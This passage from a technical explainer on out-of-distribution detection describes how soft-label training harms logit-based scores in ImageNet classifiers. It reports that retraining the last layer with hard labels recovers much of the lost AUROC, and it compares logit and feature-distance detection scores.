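Soft labels did much less harm to the distance-based score, which uses the network's features instead of its logits. Xiong and colleagues therefore kept the features of the newer models fixed and retrained only the last layer, with hard labels and no mixup or CutMix. The table shows the effect on ImageNet models with the largest logit as the score.

| Newer torchvision model | Accuracy | AUROC |
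|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% → 80.3% | 72.8% → 83.1% |
| RegNet | 83.0% → 82.9% | 75.3% → 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.6% → 83.0% | 80.5% → 84.1% |
| Swin-T | 81.6% → 81.3% | 80.2% → 86.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% → 81.0% | 75.9% → 85.9% |

For the ResNet-50, this recovered all of the lost AUROC and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A tenth of the training images was enough for most of the improvement. But the features had still been damaged to some extent. With a score that combines logits and feature distances, retraining raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 65.8% to 77.5%, well below the older model's 86.7%.

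Retraining the whole network with hard labels was no better overall than retraining the last layer. The ResNet-50's AUROC was slightly higher (83.7%), but the Swin-T's was lower (82.5%), and both models lost more accuracy.

An engineer who fine-tunes one of these models for a new task usually replaces its last layer. Training the new layer with hard labels should therefore avoid much of the problem, while label smoothing or strong mixup could reintroduce it. But hard labels may make the model overconfident on shifted images again, and Xiong and colleagues did not measure calibration. One possible compromise is to fine-tune with soft labels, then train a separate last layer with hard labels and use it only to detect unfamiliar images. Both layers can share features, so this adds little computation.

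Xiong and colleagues also propose a way to keep mixup. They train on both ordinary and blended images and add a loss term that keeps the logits higher on the ordinary ones. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with this method raised the newer ResNet-50's AUROC to 84.6%. Its accuracy was 79.9%.

### Choosing a score for the job

The harm from soft labels depends on how the system detects unfamiliar images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly on average. Mixup, CutMix and similar techniques did more harm to methods that depend on logits or on particular patterns in the features than to methods based on distances or feature statistics.

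No single score was best at every task. Ordinary confidence separated right from wrong predictions on familiar images with an AUROC of 85%, compared with 63% for feature distance. But its AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones was only 68%, compared with 84% for feature distance. A system that has to detect both misclassified and unfamiliar images may need two scores.

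The second score can come from the original pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned one. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found that the features of frozen pretrained models can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs accurately without class labels. The choice of detection method also mattered less as the models' features improved. An engineer could therefore fine-tune with soft labels and use the original model for detection, but this would require running a second network.
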